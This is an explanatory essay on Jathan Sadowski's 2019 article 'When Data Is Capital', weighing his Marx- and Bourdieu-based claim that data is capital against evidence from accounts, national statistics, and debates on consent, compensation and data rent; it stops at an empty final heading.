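# Jathan Sadowski's "When Data Is Capital" (2019)

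## What was the article responding to, and what does "capital" mean in it?

Jathan Sadowski's "When Data Is Capital" is a theoretical article about the economics and politics of data collection. *Big Data & Society* published it in January 2019 (volume 6, issue 1), when Sadowski worked at the University of Sydney. Sadowski argues that firms and governments now accumulate data much as firms have long accumulated capital, and that much of what they call "collecting" takes data from people without meaningful consent or fair payment.

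The article relies on illustrative examples and a lot of earlier scholarship rather than a dataset or formal model. The examples include remarks by executives, a Siemens promotional video, and news items such as Amazon's $13.7 billion purchase of Whole Foods. They can show that some large companies talk about data as an asset and sometimes act accordingly, but not how common this behaviour is or whether it is profitable. Sadowski also claims less than the title might suggest. He says a full theory of how different kinds of data yield value is beyond the article's scope, and he treats "data capitalism" as a shift of focus within capitalism, continuous with the earlier growth of finance, rather than a new epoch.

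Sadowski asks what economic form data takes, how value can be derived from it, and why its collection matters. The first question matters most because the answers to the other two depend on whether data is something firms sell, something they use in production, or something else.

Sadowski was responding to a recent change in how companies treated data. They used to delete it, or never collected it, because storage looked like a poor investment, but by the late 2010s they were gathering as much as they could. Sadowski takes this history from a 2016 report by Oracle and MIT Technology Review Custom. Oracle sells database software, so it profits when other companies believe this account.

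Scholars had already coined several names for the resulting economy. Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism" describes a system in which companies turn human experience into behavioural data and use it to predict and influence what people do. Nick Srnicek's "platform capitalism" emphasises the firms that own the digital platforms where others meet and trade, and gather data on what happens there.

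### Datafication and the data imperative

Datafication means turning people, things and activities into digital records that a machine can process. *Datafication* (Mejias and Couldry, 2019) traces the word to a 2013 book on big data by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who use it to mean putting something in quantified form so that someone can tabulate and analyse it. This goes further than digitising. Scanning a page produces only a picture of it, but once software has turned the picture into text, a reader can search it, count its words and compare it with a million other pages.

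Sadowski thinks "data mining" is a misleading name and prefers "data manufacturing", because data is made rather than found. For example, a runner's smart watch turns an hour in the park into a series of positions and heart rates. An engineer chose the sensors and the interval between readings, and the watch doesn't record why the runner went out.

Mejias and Couldry concentrate on data derived from human life. Sadowski also includes records of machinery, buildings and traffic. This matters for the later argument because data about a turbine, for example, has no human subject whose consent could be sought.

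Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, use the term "data imperative" for the pressure on modern organisations to collect as much data as possible, whether or not they have a use for it. They draw on a branch of sociology which holds that organisations often adopt a practice because those around them expect it, and only secondarily because it helps with the work. Professional advisers recommend collecting data, and competitors are already doing it. Fourcade and Healy think the strongest pressure is that the technology makes it possible: "we do these things because we can".

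On this account, it hardly matters that a firm has more data than it can analyse. The firm keeps old chat logs, phone recordings and images because it expects better software to make them usable one day. If it still can't see what they are good for, data brokers and analytics companies can, or claim to. Fourcade and Healy call this aspect of the imperative "ceremonial". The LPE Project's *Learning Like a State* extends the idea to governments, which face the same pressure.

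Sadowski borrows the term but broadens the demand it describes. Fourcade and Healy wrote only of collecting as much data as possible, while Sadowski writes of collecting all data, "from all sources, by any means possible". Sadowski also explains the demand differently, putting the accumulation of capital at the centre, whereas Fourcade and Healy attribute much of it to conformity. Both explanations can be true of the same company. From outside, a firm that hoards data because everyone else does looks very like one that hoards it as an investment, so a warehouse of unused records doesn't show which explanation applies.

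### Two earlier views: raw material and commodity

Sadowski wants to replace two common accounts of what data is, economically speaking.

The better-known view is that data is "the new oil". In 2017 *The Economist* ran a cover about the world's most valuable resource, showing offshore rigs with the names of Facebook, Google and Uber. On this view, data is a raw material that companies refine and use to make other things. The comparison fits in that a single unprocessed record is rarely worth much, but it misdescribes where data comes from. Oil was underground before anyone drilled for it, while a runner's heart rate becomes data only because a company built a device to record it. Mejias and Couldry cite the legal scholar Lauren Scholz, who objects that the metaphor "sidesteps evaluation of any misappropriation or exploitation". Treating data as something found in the ground leaves out the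 people whom companies might otherwise have to ask or pay.

The other account treats data as a commodity, a good produced to be sold, with the users of online services as its producers. *Dallas Smythe Today* (Fuchs, 2012) traces this idea to the Canadian media scholar Dallas Smythe, who asked in 1951 what commercial broadcasters sell. His answer was that they sell their audiences to advertisers, and that the programmes, which viewers get at no charge, are a "free lunch" to attract those audiences. In the 1970s Smythe named this product the "audience commodity" and argued that viewers work for advertisers, without wages, by learning to want the advertised goods.

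Television audiences were hard to count, so a ratings industry grew up to estimate them, and its figures helped set the price. Fuchs argues that Smythe's idea fits social media even better than television. Television viewers mostly watch, while Facebook users write posts, upload pictures, name friends and click on things, and the platform records all of it. *Digital Labour and the Internet Prosumer Commodity* ("prosumer" blends "producer" and "consumer") lists what is new about the resulting "data commodity": constant real-time surveillance where broadcasters needed audience studies, advertisements aimed at individuals, and algorithmic auctions. Fuchs calls the users' activity digital labour, though whether it is work, and whether it is unpaid, is disputed.

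The commodity view has a problem even if one accepts its claim about labour. An advertiser on a social network typically pays to show a message to a chosen group of people, while the platform keeps the records used to choose them. Those records seem more like the company's equipment than goods for sale. Fuchs concedes that platforms don't sell all their data commodities all the time, but replies that the exploitation happens earlier, when users produce the data and the company appropriates it. That may be enough to defend the charge of exploitation, but it doesn't show that data never offered for sale is a commodity. Sadowski therefore has some grounds for complaining that too much of the literature assumes the commodity form without arguing for it.

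### Capital in Marx: money that has to keep moving

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx defines capital by how money circulates, whereas in everyday speech the word means a sum of money or perhaps a factory. He contrasts two circuits, in which C stands for a commodity and M for money.

Suppose a potter sells some bowls for £50 and spends the money on a winter coat. This is C–M–C, selling in order to buy. The potter starts with one useful thing and ends with another, using money only as a means of exchange. The circuit ends once the potter has the coat. If the potter later makes and sells more bowls, that is a new circuit, prompted by a new want.

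Now look at the same sale from the other side of the counter. The buyer is a merchant, who pays £50 for the bowls and resells them for £60. This is M–C–M′, buying in order to sell for more. The merchant has no use for bowls. The circuit begins and ends with money, so the only thing that can give it a point is a difference in amount:

M′ = M + ΔM, or here £60 = £50 + £10.

Marx calls the increment, ΔM, surplus value. The original £50 is capital because it goes through this movement. In Marx's terms, the merchant "advances" money, whereas the potter spends it.

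Marx concludes that the second circuit, the circulation of capital, has no limits. A potter can have enough coats, but £60 differs from £50 only in quantity, so the merchant's reason for advancing the £50 applies equally to the £60, which would come back as £72 at the same rate of gain. Money is not capital in itself, because if the merchant locks the £60 in a chest, it becomes a hoard and never grows. Marx's miser and capitalist both want endless wealth, but the miser tries to get it by keeping money out of circulation, while the capitalist keeps putting it back in.

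This leaves the source of the extra £10 unexplained. If the merchant simply bought at a low price and sold at a higher one, somebody else is £10 worse off and society has gained nothing. Marx looks for the source in production, where he distinguishes between constant and variable capital.

The merchant now opens a workshop, spends £30 on clay, fuel and wear to the kiln and £20 on wages, and again sells the bowls for £60. According to Marx, the clay, fuel and kiln transfer only their own £30 of value to the bowls, so he calls that part of the outlay constant capital. The potters' work adds £30 of new value, though their wages were only £20. Marx calls the wage outlay variable capital because it returns as a larger sum, and the £10 difference is surplus value. This calculation depends on his view that labour is the source of new value, which most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject.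 The two circuits are easier to accept, since one can agree that capital is money advanced to return as more money without agreeing about who creates the increase.

Sadowski uses this vocabulary to restate the older views of data. "The new oil" makes data a piece of constant capital, like the clay, and the digital-labour account makes it a commodity, like the bowls. This makes it harder to claim that both views miss data's character as capital. Constant capital is already capital, and for Marx, a commodity on its way to being sold at a profit is one of the two forms capital takes as it circulates, the other being money. If Marx were the article's only theorist, "data is capital" would not be much of an alternative to either view, which is probably why the article needs a second theorist.

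### Capital in Bourdieu: resources that convert

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu came to the subject of capital while trying to explain why children from different social classes do so unequally well in school. He thought neither natural talent nor the money spent on teaching adequately explained the difference. In *Forms of Capital* (1986), he argues that money is only one of the resources that people accumulate and use to get ahead.

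Economic capital converts immediately and directly into money, and the law may protect it as property. Cultural capital is what a person has absorbed, owns or can certify, such as a cultivated way of speaking, a collection of paintings or an academic qualification. Social capital is the resources a person can draw on through lasting connections, such as family, a club or old schoolfriends. It depends on how many people they know and how much capital those people have. Bourdieu uses "convertibility" to mean that cultural and social capital can turn into economic capital, but only under certain conditions.

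A university degree shows how people can turn money into cultural capital and back into money. Parents with money can pay the fees and give their child years free from the need to earn, but the student has to put in the time personally. Bourdieu compares this to getting a suntan, which nobody can do for someone else. The university then issues a certificate, and an employer pays its holder a higher salary.

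The conversion is risky because a degree's value depends partly on its scarcity. If far more people graduate while the student is studying, the degree may be worth less than the family expected when it started paying. Bourdieu describes this as a change in the "conversion rate". The graduate also cannot sell the degree or leave it to an heir. Some kinds of capital are useless without others. A rich person can buy a machine, but to run it they need the relevant skill or must hire someone who has it.

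Bourdieu holds that economic capital is at the root of all the other kinds, but that the others never reduce to it entirely. They work partly because their economic origins are hidden. A degree, for example, looks like proof of merit, and it would help its holder less if everyone saw it as a product of parental wealth.

Sadowski presents Bourdieu as expanding on Marx, and the notion of "data capital" draws on both, though they mean slightly different things by "capital". For Marx, capital is a movement, and money that drops out of it stops being capital. Bourdieu's capital is closer to a stock of power that a person holds and may or may not use. In Marx's sense, £50 left in a drawer for ten years is no longer capital, whereas someone who leaves a degree certificate there still has cultural capital in Bourdieu's sense, even if no employer ever pays for it.

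## In what sense is data capital, and does the claim hold?

Sadowski uses "data capital" to mean small, separate pieces of digital information that machines can process and that are easy to combine and move. Records from a shop's loyalty cards are data capital because the owner can merge them with records from other branches, analyse them with software and send a copy abroad in seconds. A shopkeeper's memory of what a regular customer likes is not data capital, although it is knowledge and may bring in money.

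Sadowski then borrows from Bourdieu to argue that data capital is rooted in economic capital but distinct from it, and that its holder can convert it into money under certain conditions. He adds that it takes institutional form in smart devices, online platforms, cables and server farms. This part of the comparison is loose, because Bourdieu's example of institutional form is a degree, which certifies its holder's competence, and a server farm has no such function.

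Because firms can continually capture and circulate this kind of data, Sadowski concludes that its collection follows Marx's endless circuit of capital (M–C–M′–C–M″ and so on). Firms sell products that create data, build infrastructure to manage it, and then collect more. They care as little about any one record as Marx's capitalist cares about any one sale. On this account, that is why firms gather data before they know what to do with it. Sadowski accepts that the conditions for turning the data into money may never arrive, but thinks firms will keep accumulating it anyway.

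### The evidence from business

A "Big Data strategist" at Oracle said in 2015 that data "fulfils the literal textbook definition of capital". Economics textbooks usually define capital as things people have produced and use to make other things. The OECD paper *Measuring data as an asset* treats data similarly, as an input that firms can store and use in production. So even if the strategist was right, data isn't necessarily capital in Marx's or Bourdieu's sense.

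Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had held senior posts at Google, Baidu and Coursera, gave better evidence at a public talk in 2017. Ng said that at large companies "sometimes we launch products not for the revenue, but for the data", and that this happened quite often. Ng had worked at companies that make such decisions and wasn't selling database software. But Ng also said that the companies then make money from the data through a different product. They are willing to wait for the revenue, which is quite different from accumulating data as an end in itself.

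Sadowski's most detailed case concerns household appliances. A smart refrigerator can record what its owners eat and when, and the manufacturer can use this to send them advertisements or recommend sponsored recipes. In 2017 the American manufacturer Whirlpool asked the US government to impose tariffs on its Korean competitors LG and Samsung, whose cheap smart appliances were taking its customers. Following *The New Yorker*, Sadowski explains the low prices as a way to gain customers, collect more data and profit later. That is possible, but Sadowski gives no figures for what either company earned from appliance data. A manufacturer with lower costs, or one that simply wanted a bigger share of the market, might have charged the same prices.

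Sadowski finds another parallel in trade policy. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, opposed proposals to make foreign companies keep data about EU citizens on servers in Europe, writing in 2015 that barriers to the free flow of data are in effect barriers to trade. Sadowski sees Bildt's argument as extending to data the freedom of movement that governments had already given to finance. However, people make the same argument for goods such as cars and cheese, so it would equally support the view that data is a commodity.

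### What firms and governments do with data

Sadowski announces five ways of deriving value from data and then lists six. He doesn't claim that the list is complete.

| Use of data | Sadowski's examples |
|---|---|
| Profiling and targeting people | Personalised advertisements, credit scores, prices that vary by customer |
| Optimising systems | Sensors on factory machines; a wristband, patented by Amazon, that tracks warehouse workers' hands |
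| Managing and controlling things | Engineers directing city traffic, police using facial recognition, people monitoring their own diet |
| Modelling probabilities | HunchLab, a tool for predicting crime from data that includes school locations and phases of the moon |
| Building things | Uber, which needs live data on drivers and passengers; AI and self-driving vehicles |
| Raising the value of assets | Sensors that help buildings and machines last longer |

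The list shows how far the demand for data extends beyond advertising, but several of the examples involve no profit, which is a problem for the theory. Someone who records their meals to improve their health, like the potter who wanted a coat, stops when the purpose is met. Sadowski says that the value of data need not be monetary, which fits Bourdieu's kind of capital but not Marx's.

When data does contribute to profit, it is mostly as a means of production, like the potters' kiln. The factory owner uses sensor readings to waste less material, and Uber uses locations to match drivers with passengers. In Marx's terms, data used this way is constant capital. Sadowski says the "new oil" view, which he hoped to improve on, also treats data as constant capital.

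### Convertible does not mean endlessly growing

The argument is weakest where it moves from Bourdieu to Marx. People don't necessarily want to accumulate something without limit just because they can convert it into money. A degree can lead to a higher salary, but few graduates feel driven to keep acquiring degrees.

Marx's point that sums of money differ only in size doesn't apply to data, which varies in kind. Ten million turbine readings and ten million supermarket receipts are the same number of records, but a company that can use one set may have no use for the other. Bolaño and Zanghelini's *Economia dos dados* cites the example of Norwegian climate data, which is useless for deciding prison policy in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza. So "more data" is much vaguer than "more money" unless we know what the data is about and who wants it.

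One way to repair the argument is to put data in the middle of the circuit. If D stands for data, a firm advances money to gather data and uses the data to get more money back:

M → D → M′

Ng's remark and Sadowski's account of the cheap appliances both fit this reading well. But the endless drive is now the familiar drive for profit, and data is one of the things firms spend money on to make a profit, as the merchant does with bowls. This plausibly describes a good deal of business behaviour, but it doesn't require a new form of capital.

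Sadowski suggests that data might be special because its value rises faster than its quantity, since a larger and more varied collection has more uses, and because systems that run on data generate more of it as they operate. If this were generally true, firms would always have some reason to collect more. But he doesn't measure the effect, and it can't hold for every collection, since the ten-millionth reading from a turbine that is working normally may add almost nothing. Even where it holds, firms collect more for the extra money or power that the larger collection brings.

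Data that is never used is harder to count as capital. Keeping it is still an investment if the company expects a return, as when an investor buys a field in the hope that someone will build a road past it. If the company no longer expects a return but keeps collecting data, it resembles Marx's miser more than his capitalist, and Fourcade and Healy's explanation, that organisations copy one another, seems more likely.

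### Do investors treat data as an asset?

Sadowski also argues that firms and governments treat data as capital. This gives his claim some support, because treating things as capital is part of what makes them capital. Employers give a degree much of its value by rewarding it, and £50 becomes capital through what the merchant does with it. But firms and governments can call data an asset in a speech or a promotional video without committing to anything. What companies record in their accounts and what investors ask them about are more informative.

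*Data as asset?* (Birch, Cochrane and Ward, 2021) did this for Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook, starting with the balance sheets of the 200 largest US corporations. *What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?* (2021), their summary of the study, reports that tangible assets such as buildings and machines fell from nearly 60% of total assets in the early 1980s to less than 30%. Intangible assets, which include patents and trademarks, rose from under 1% to more than 30% by 2016.

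The companies with the most personal data had unusually small shares of intangible assets, whereas one would expect especially large shares if personal data accounted for much of this rise. The share was about 30% for the top 200 as a whole, but under 10% at Amazon and Google and 15% at Facebook. All three had more than doubled their share of tangible assets since going public.

Birch and colleagues couldn't tell where data would appear in the accounts, so they turned to ten years of earnings calls, in which executives present their results and financial analysts question them. The phrase "personal data" hardly ever came up. The analysts wanted to know about "monetization", specifically of users. The researchers conclude that users and their engagement are the real asset. They argue that a company can't legally own personal data, but it can control access to its users through terms of service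 and technical restrictions, and then earn a continuing income from subscriptions, advertising or fees. They think this asset may be fragile, because bots and click farms can fake user activity.

One objection to the balance-sheet evidence is that accountants leave out most of the data a company collects for itself, and the rules support this. Under the international standard, the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*, a company doesn't recognise customer lists "and similar items" as assets if it generated them internally. The five companies follow similar US rules, under which companies generally record intangibles as assets when they acquire them and as an expense when they develop them, according to CFO Dive. TXCPA (2026), an explainer on the US rules, notes that databases of customer or credit information can qualify as separate assets because companies often sell them.

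Suppose one retailer spends ten years building a customer database and another buys a very similar one. The second may record an asset on its balance sheet while the first records nothing. Google's low share of intangibles could therefore mean that it built most of its intangibles, while other large companies bought theirs through takeovers. Birch and colleagues themselves mention takeovers and changes in accounting practice as partial causes of the long-term rise. So we can learn very little from the balance sheets about whether data is an asset.

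The earnings calls are better evidence, because no accounting rule stops an analyst from asking about data. A search for "personal data" could still miss some discussion, since people in the advertising business may talk about targeting or measurement instead. User numbers are also a kind of data. But if investors valued these companies for their stores of records, analysts would probably ask about them more. Investors seem to care more about the relationship with users, which produces new records and new revenue as long as it lasts. The study covers only personal data at five companies, so it doesn't show how investors think about data from turbines or factories.

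### Does stored data have any value?

In *Data Economy*, Bolaño and Zanghelini (2025) object on Marxist grounds to the kind of claim Sadowski makes. They agree that data isn't automatically a commodity, but deny that it is automatically capital, or even a raw material with value of its own. Marx distinguished between things that labour merely separates from their natural surroundings and raw materials, which earlier labour has altered. Bolaño and Zanghelini put stored data in the first group because tracking software has only detached it from the people it describes. In their view, it gains value once someone with the right skills selects, organises and structures it for a purpose.

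They compare large data stores to unexplored oilfields, and also to common land that a landowner has fenced off. Fencing the land gives the owner control of it without making it any more valuable in Marx's sense. Similarly, a platform can have exclusive control of records that could be very useful but, on this theory, have no value. It follows that browsing the web isn't productive labour, and they reject Fuchs's view that internet users are unpaid workers. They argue that work in Marx's sense is intentional, and that people who leave a digital trail while looking something up aren't trying to make anything for the platform.

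The obvious difficulty is that companies do pay for data. Bolaño and Zanghelini's answer is that it may serve as fictitious capital, Marx's term for a tradable claim on income that may never materialise. Take a bond that pays £5 a year indefinitely. If the usual rate of interest is 5%, buyers will pay about £100 for it:

£5 ÷ 0.05 = £100

The borrower may have spent the original loan long ago. The £100 is what people will pay today for the expected payments. If they start to doubt that the payments will arrive, the price falls, even though no workshop or machine has been damaged.

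A data broker might sell a package of records by promising that it will help the buyer predict what people will purchase. Bolaño and Zanghelini think the price of such packages rests on expected future income, and that trade in them can encourage speculation. They offer this as a hypothesis and give no prices or sales figures to test it. They make an exception for data that is already part of a specific process, such as records that help coordinate work in a car factory.

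Unlike Sadowski's, their account explains how data could have no value in Marx's sense and still sell for a high price. The weak point of their account is the claim that capturing data adds no value. A miner also only separates coal from its surroundings, yet the coal has value in Marx's theory because mining it takes labour. Engineers have to design, install and maintain the systems that record data, and they decide what to record. If Sadowski is right that data is manufactured, it's hard to see why their labour should add no value.

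The theory of fictitious capital fits data brokers better than Google or Facebook, which mainly sell access to an audience and keep the data they collect. Investors trade shares in these two companies. A share is a claim on future income, so the fictitious capital may be the share, with data as one of the reasons people expect that income.

### Data as capital in official statistics

National statisticians have recently begun to count data as capital too, in a different sense. The System of National Accounts is the international standard for calculating GDP and related figures. On 10 June 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council passed *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a resolution on the new edition, without a vote. The new edition is the first to explicitly treat data as something that organisations produce and can hold as an asset.

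Under the previous edition of the System of National Accounts, from 2008, statisticians were to count the cost of preparing data for a database but exclude the cost of producing or acquiring the data itself. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* explains that the 2008 edition treated data as information that existed before anyone recorded it. The new edition separates facts in the world from the digital record of them, and treats recording as production. This is close to Sadowski's idea of data manufacturing, and it contradicts Bolaño and Zanghelini's view that capture adds nothing.

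Organisations make most of their data themselves, so there is usually no market price to go by. The handbook tells statisticians to add up the costs instead. They take the wages of people in data-related occupations, estimate the share of working time these people spend producing data, and add a mark-up for other costs and a return on capital. If a company pays its analysts £200,000, they spend a quarter of their time producing data, and the mark-up is 50%, the calculation is:

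£200,000 × 0.25 × 1.5 = £75,000

The statisticians would count £75,000 of investment in data and, without better information, assume that the asset lasts five years on average.

Experimental estimates using this approach are large. *Valuing the U.S. data economy using machine learning and online job postings* estimates that US businesses' annual investment in data they produced themselves rose from $84 billion in 2002 to $186 billion in 2021. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) puts total data investment at £287–303 billion in 2024, or 11–12% of the economy's value added, up from 9–10% in 2009. The UK figure is much broader than the new standard's definition of data, because it includes software, research and development, and artistic works.

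These estimates measure spending on data rather than the amount of data, so they don't directly show the constant accumulation Sadowski describes. The UK report acknowledges that its method misses gains from automation. A firm that found a cheaper way to record twice as much data could therefore appear to be investing less. The UK estimates of how staff spend their time also come from a single survey in 2022–23, so they are a poor guide to whether people spent more of their time producing data over the years.

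Valuing data at cost also gives the £75,000 of data the same value whether it later earns the company £10 million or nothing. *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* criticises cost-based estimates for missing the large rents (income from controlling access to something) that data can yield. For Marx, money becomes capital by returning more than was spent, and valuing data at cost leaves out that excess.

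The new standard also excludes data that brings its owner no direct economic benefit, such as records that are only a by-product of other work. In principle, this rules out much of the data that interests Sadowski most, which firms collect in case it becomes useful. But statisticians can't inspect each company's records. They count the work of people whose job is to produce data and assume that their employers intend to use it, so their estimates probably include some of the data that firms collect just in case.

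According to the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the new standard, people who let companies collect data about them are neither producing anything nor providing a service. If a company pays someone for this permission, statisticians add the payment to the cost of the company's data asset and record what the person receives as rent.

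## When does collecting data become extraction?

Statisticians can count data as a company's investment whether or not the company had any right to collect it. Sadowski uses "extraction" for taking data "without meaningful consent and fair compensation" for the people who produce it or whom it describes, but doesn't say whether both must be missing. Few people would call it extraction when patients gladly give their records to a cancer study that pays them nothing. But most would object if a shop secretly filmed its customers at home, even if it later sent each of them a generous cheque. Consent therefore seems to matter more than payment.

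### Consent

Companies usually ask for consent through an end-user licence agreement, the terms people must click "agree" to before they can use a website or app. Every user gets the same terms and cannot negotiate them, so someone who dislikes a clause about location data must either accept the whole agreement or go without the service. Sadowski thinks "acquiescence" describes this better than "consent".

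Whether data collection is extraction depends partly on whether people understand what they are agreeing to and how easily they can refuse. Take-it-or-leave-it terms alone don't make it extraction, because train passengers don't negotiate their terms of travel either.

On understanding, Sadowski cites a 2012 article for the claim that reading the privacy policies a person typically encounters in a year would take 76 eight-hour days. The original estimate was much lower. It comes from McDonald and Cranor (2008), who took the 75 most popular websites and found that an average policy would take about 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. According to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, they estimated that the average American visited 1,462 websites a year:

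1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours, or about 30 eight-hour days

The 76 days would be 608 hours, roughly two and a half times the 244-hour figure. Both figures are based on web use in the late 2000s and are a poor guide to today's total. Still, a month of full-time reading supports Sadowski's point nearly as well as two and a half months. Even Cranor, who studies privacy policies professionally, said she didn't spend 244 hours a year reading them, according to Tkacik's *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (2017).

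People may have a fair idea of what they are agreeing to without reading the terms. Most users of a map app know that it records their location. But they can't know what companies will do with the data later. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen gives the example of people who tagged their friends in online photos in 2009. Even if they had read every word of the terms, they couldn't have known that companies working with the police would use the pictures for facial recognition ten years later.

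People can easily refuse a game, but it is much harder to refuse a service that their employer or school expects them to use. Sadowski's case is therefore stronger against some companies than others, and it is strongest when they collect data without asking, as with the robotic vacuum cleaners he mentions that secretly mapped their owners' homes. A turbine has no privacy, so the test doesn't apply to it, but it may apply to the engineer whose work the turbine's sensors also record.

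### Compensation

Sadowski asks what, if anything, people receive for their data, and how this compares with what companies make from it. Users of Google's search engine or Facebook get a service without paying money. Sadowski acknowledges that some people consider this a fair exchange, but says far more companies give people nothing for their data. Data brokers, for example, compile files on people from many sources and sell those files, often without the people knowing.

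Sadowski cites a 2016 estimate that data brokers took in $200 billion a year, and notes that Experian, Equifax and TransUnion each earned billions. These mid-2010s figures are revenue, before brokers pay for staff and computing, so they don't show how much brokers owe the people in their files. Someone with a good credit record may also benefit by getting a cheaper loan, even though no broker pays them.

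Comparing what people receive for their data with what the company gains from it is a harder test to use, because nearly every business sells things for more than it paid for the ingredients. A café isn't exploiting coffee growers merely because a cup costs more than the beans. Sadowski needs some idea of a fair price to call the gap unfair.

### Why a fair price is hard to set

One person's data is worth very little alone, and Savona (2026), in *Data value and data governance*, says it has value only in combination with other people's. A natural way to set each person's share is to pay them what their data adds to the collection, but that amount depends heavily on how the collection's value grows with its size.

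Suppose a company's data about *n* people is worth *n*² pounds. Data about 100 people is worth £10,000 and data about 99 is worth £9,801, so the hundredth person adds £199. Everyone has an equal claim to be the hundredth person, since the company would lose £199 if any one of them left. But paying each of them £199 would cost £19,900, almost twice what the data is worth.

Now suppose data about *n* people is worth 1,000√*n* pounds, so each new person adds less than the one before. Data about 10,000 people is worth £100,000, and the last person adds about £5. If the company pays everyone that amount, it spends about £50,000 and keeps the other half.

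| Way of paying | 100 people, data worth *n*² | 10,000 people, data worth 1,000√*n* |
|---|---|---|
| What each person adds at the margin | £199 each, £19,900 in all | About £5 each, £50,000 in all |
| What each person's data is worth alone | £1 each, £100 in all | £1,000 each, £10 million in all |
| Equal shares of the whole value | £100 each, £10,000 in all | £10 each, £100,000 in all |

Equal shares at least add up to the total, but they leave nothing for the people who built the system and ignore differences between people's data.

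Sadowski suggests that the value of data rises faster than its quantity, which is something like the first case. If he is right, even an honest company might be unable to pay everyone what they add. In the second case it could easily afford to, but each person would have little bargaining power, because the company would lose little if one of them left. Your data can also have low marginal value because other people have disclosed theirs. If a thousand of your neighbours have revealed their shopping habits, a supermarket can guess yours and has less reason to pay you for them. In that case, a low market price for your data is poor evidence that you have lost little.

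### What exactly do companies take?

If data is manufactured, as Sadowski argues, it is harder to say that a company takes it from someone. The runner in the park never had a file of heart rates for the watch company to take, because the company made the file. *Privacy, Data and the Individual*, a paper that compares privacy with property, also holds that data exists because people measure, gather and organise it. If making something gives the maker a claim to it, the company's claim to the file looks stronger than the runner's.

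The runner can lose control over who knows about their heart. A photographer who takes a picture through a bedroom window is hardly excused by having made the picture, or by the fact that the person inside never owned it. On this reading, Sadowski can say that data is manufactured and still object to collecting it without consent, as long as his objection is to recording people and using the record, and doesn't depend on their having owned the data beforehand.

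"Theft" is then the wrong word for taking data without consent. Sadowski argues that taking something without consent is theft, and that the moral problem remains when the thing taken is information. But stealing a bicycle deprives its owner of it, whereas recording a runner's heart rate doesn't take it away, and the runner may also have a copy of the data. Economists call data non-rival because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. As Savona points out, however, people who have shared their data can't control what others do with it next, which is a real loss but more like a breach of confidence than a theft.

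The difference affects the remedy. Returning the bicycle undoes most of the harm, but sending the runner another copy of the file doesn't help. Deleting the file might undo the harm if nobody has passed it on. European data protection law gives people rights to see, erase and move their personal data, though Savona notes that lawyers dispute whether the law also gives people anything like a right to sell that data.

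### Is using the internet work?

Sadowski also accuses companies of exploitation, which he describes as failing to make a fair offer for work someone has done or a thing they have sold. He says companies gain billions of dollars in surplus value from users' "digital labour". Here he borrows from one of the two accounts of data he set out to replace.

Fuchs gives the boldest version of the claim. Marx calculated the rate of exploitation by dividing surplus value by wages. For the potters, this was £10 ÷ £20, or 50%. Social media users receive no wages, so Fuchs concludes that their rate of exploitation approaches infinity.

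Bolaño and Zanghelini think Fuchs's theory makes nonsense of Marx. They point out that browsing lacks intention and that the platform doesn't hire its users or buy their capacity to work. Under Fuchs's theory, a factory owner looking at holiday photos would be an exploited worker. They add that if companies had such a vast supply of free labour, capitalism would have overcome its structural crisis long ago. They also worry that calling everyone online a worker plays down the exploitation of wage workers.

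The best reply is to concede the point about browsing and defend a narrower claim. Someone who writes a restaurant review is deliberately making something, and the platform uses it to attract other visitors. The reviewer may not care about the platform's profits, but the potters needn't care about the workshop's either. This answers the objection about intention for reviews, posts and videos, but not the one about the missing wage. Dantas and Raulino, whom Bolaño and Zanghelini also criticise, argue that users' activity creates value without a wage and that platforms capture this value as rent by restricting access to the data. Their argument assumes that the activity is productive labour, which is the point in dispute.

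Sadowski could also drop the claim about labour. A dealer who pays £5 for a painting they know to be worth £5,000 exploits the seller without employing them. Sadowski's description of exploitation allows for this, since it covers things people have sold as well as work they have done. But he would then have to give up Marx's measure of surplus value, and would again need a fair price to compare with what people get.

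### Separating productivity from rent

A more promising approach is to ask how much of a company's income from data depends on keeping others out. Mohades and Savona (2026), in *Data Rent and Surplus Value in the Digital Economy*, an early draft, build a Marxian model that separates the gains from using data from the rent that an owner can charge for exclusive control of it. Simplified a little, their equation for the rate of profit is:

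r = (σ + g(1 − θ)) ÷ (q + 1)

Here σ is the surplus value per pound of wages without data, and g is the amount that data adds to it. The owner of the data takes a share θ of g as rent, and q is spending on materials and equipment per pound of wages.

The pottery workshop spends £30 on materials and equipment and £20 on wages, and makes a surplus of £10, so σ is 0.5, q is 1.5 and the rate of profit is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20%. Suppose that data from a platform raises the surplus to £15, which makes g 0.25. If the workshop gets the data free, θ is 0 and its rate of profit rises to 30%. If the platform is the only supplier and charges the full £5, θ is 1 and the rate of profit stays at 20%, even though the data is just as useful. Mohades and Savona conclude that if companies shared data, they could keep the productivity gains and the rent would disappear.

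The charge of extraction applies more clearly to the income a broker earns only because nobody else has the records. That income is more objectionable than the part that pays for cleaning and organising the records, which someone would have to do under any system of ownership.

The model is less helpful about what companies owe the people the data describes. Mohades and Savona say that platforms extract rent from users as well as from other businesses, but their equations only divide up the surplus that employees produce. They include no payment to users and no measure of what users contribute. The gain from data is also open to objection, because in the model it comes from getting more surplus out of each pound of wages, for instance by monitoring workers more closely. If every workshop had the data, the platform would lose its £5, but the potters might work harder for the same pay.

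Removing the rent also doesn't solve the problem of consent. In the model, profits are highest when companies share all data and nobody has any privacy. Mohades and Savona don't recommend this, because the rate of profit doesn't measure workers' welfare or the value of privacy itself. They favour full sharing with strong privacy protection.

They also try to explain the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Studies they cite found that it reduced website activity by about 12% and increased market concentration by 17%. They think the law made data scarcer without giving smaller companies access to the data the largest already held. This is plausible, but their calculation supports it only weakly, because they themselves chose the levels of privacy and sharing before and after the law, and they treated the 12% fall in activity as an equal fall in the rate of profit.

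### Capital controls and public ownership

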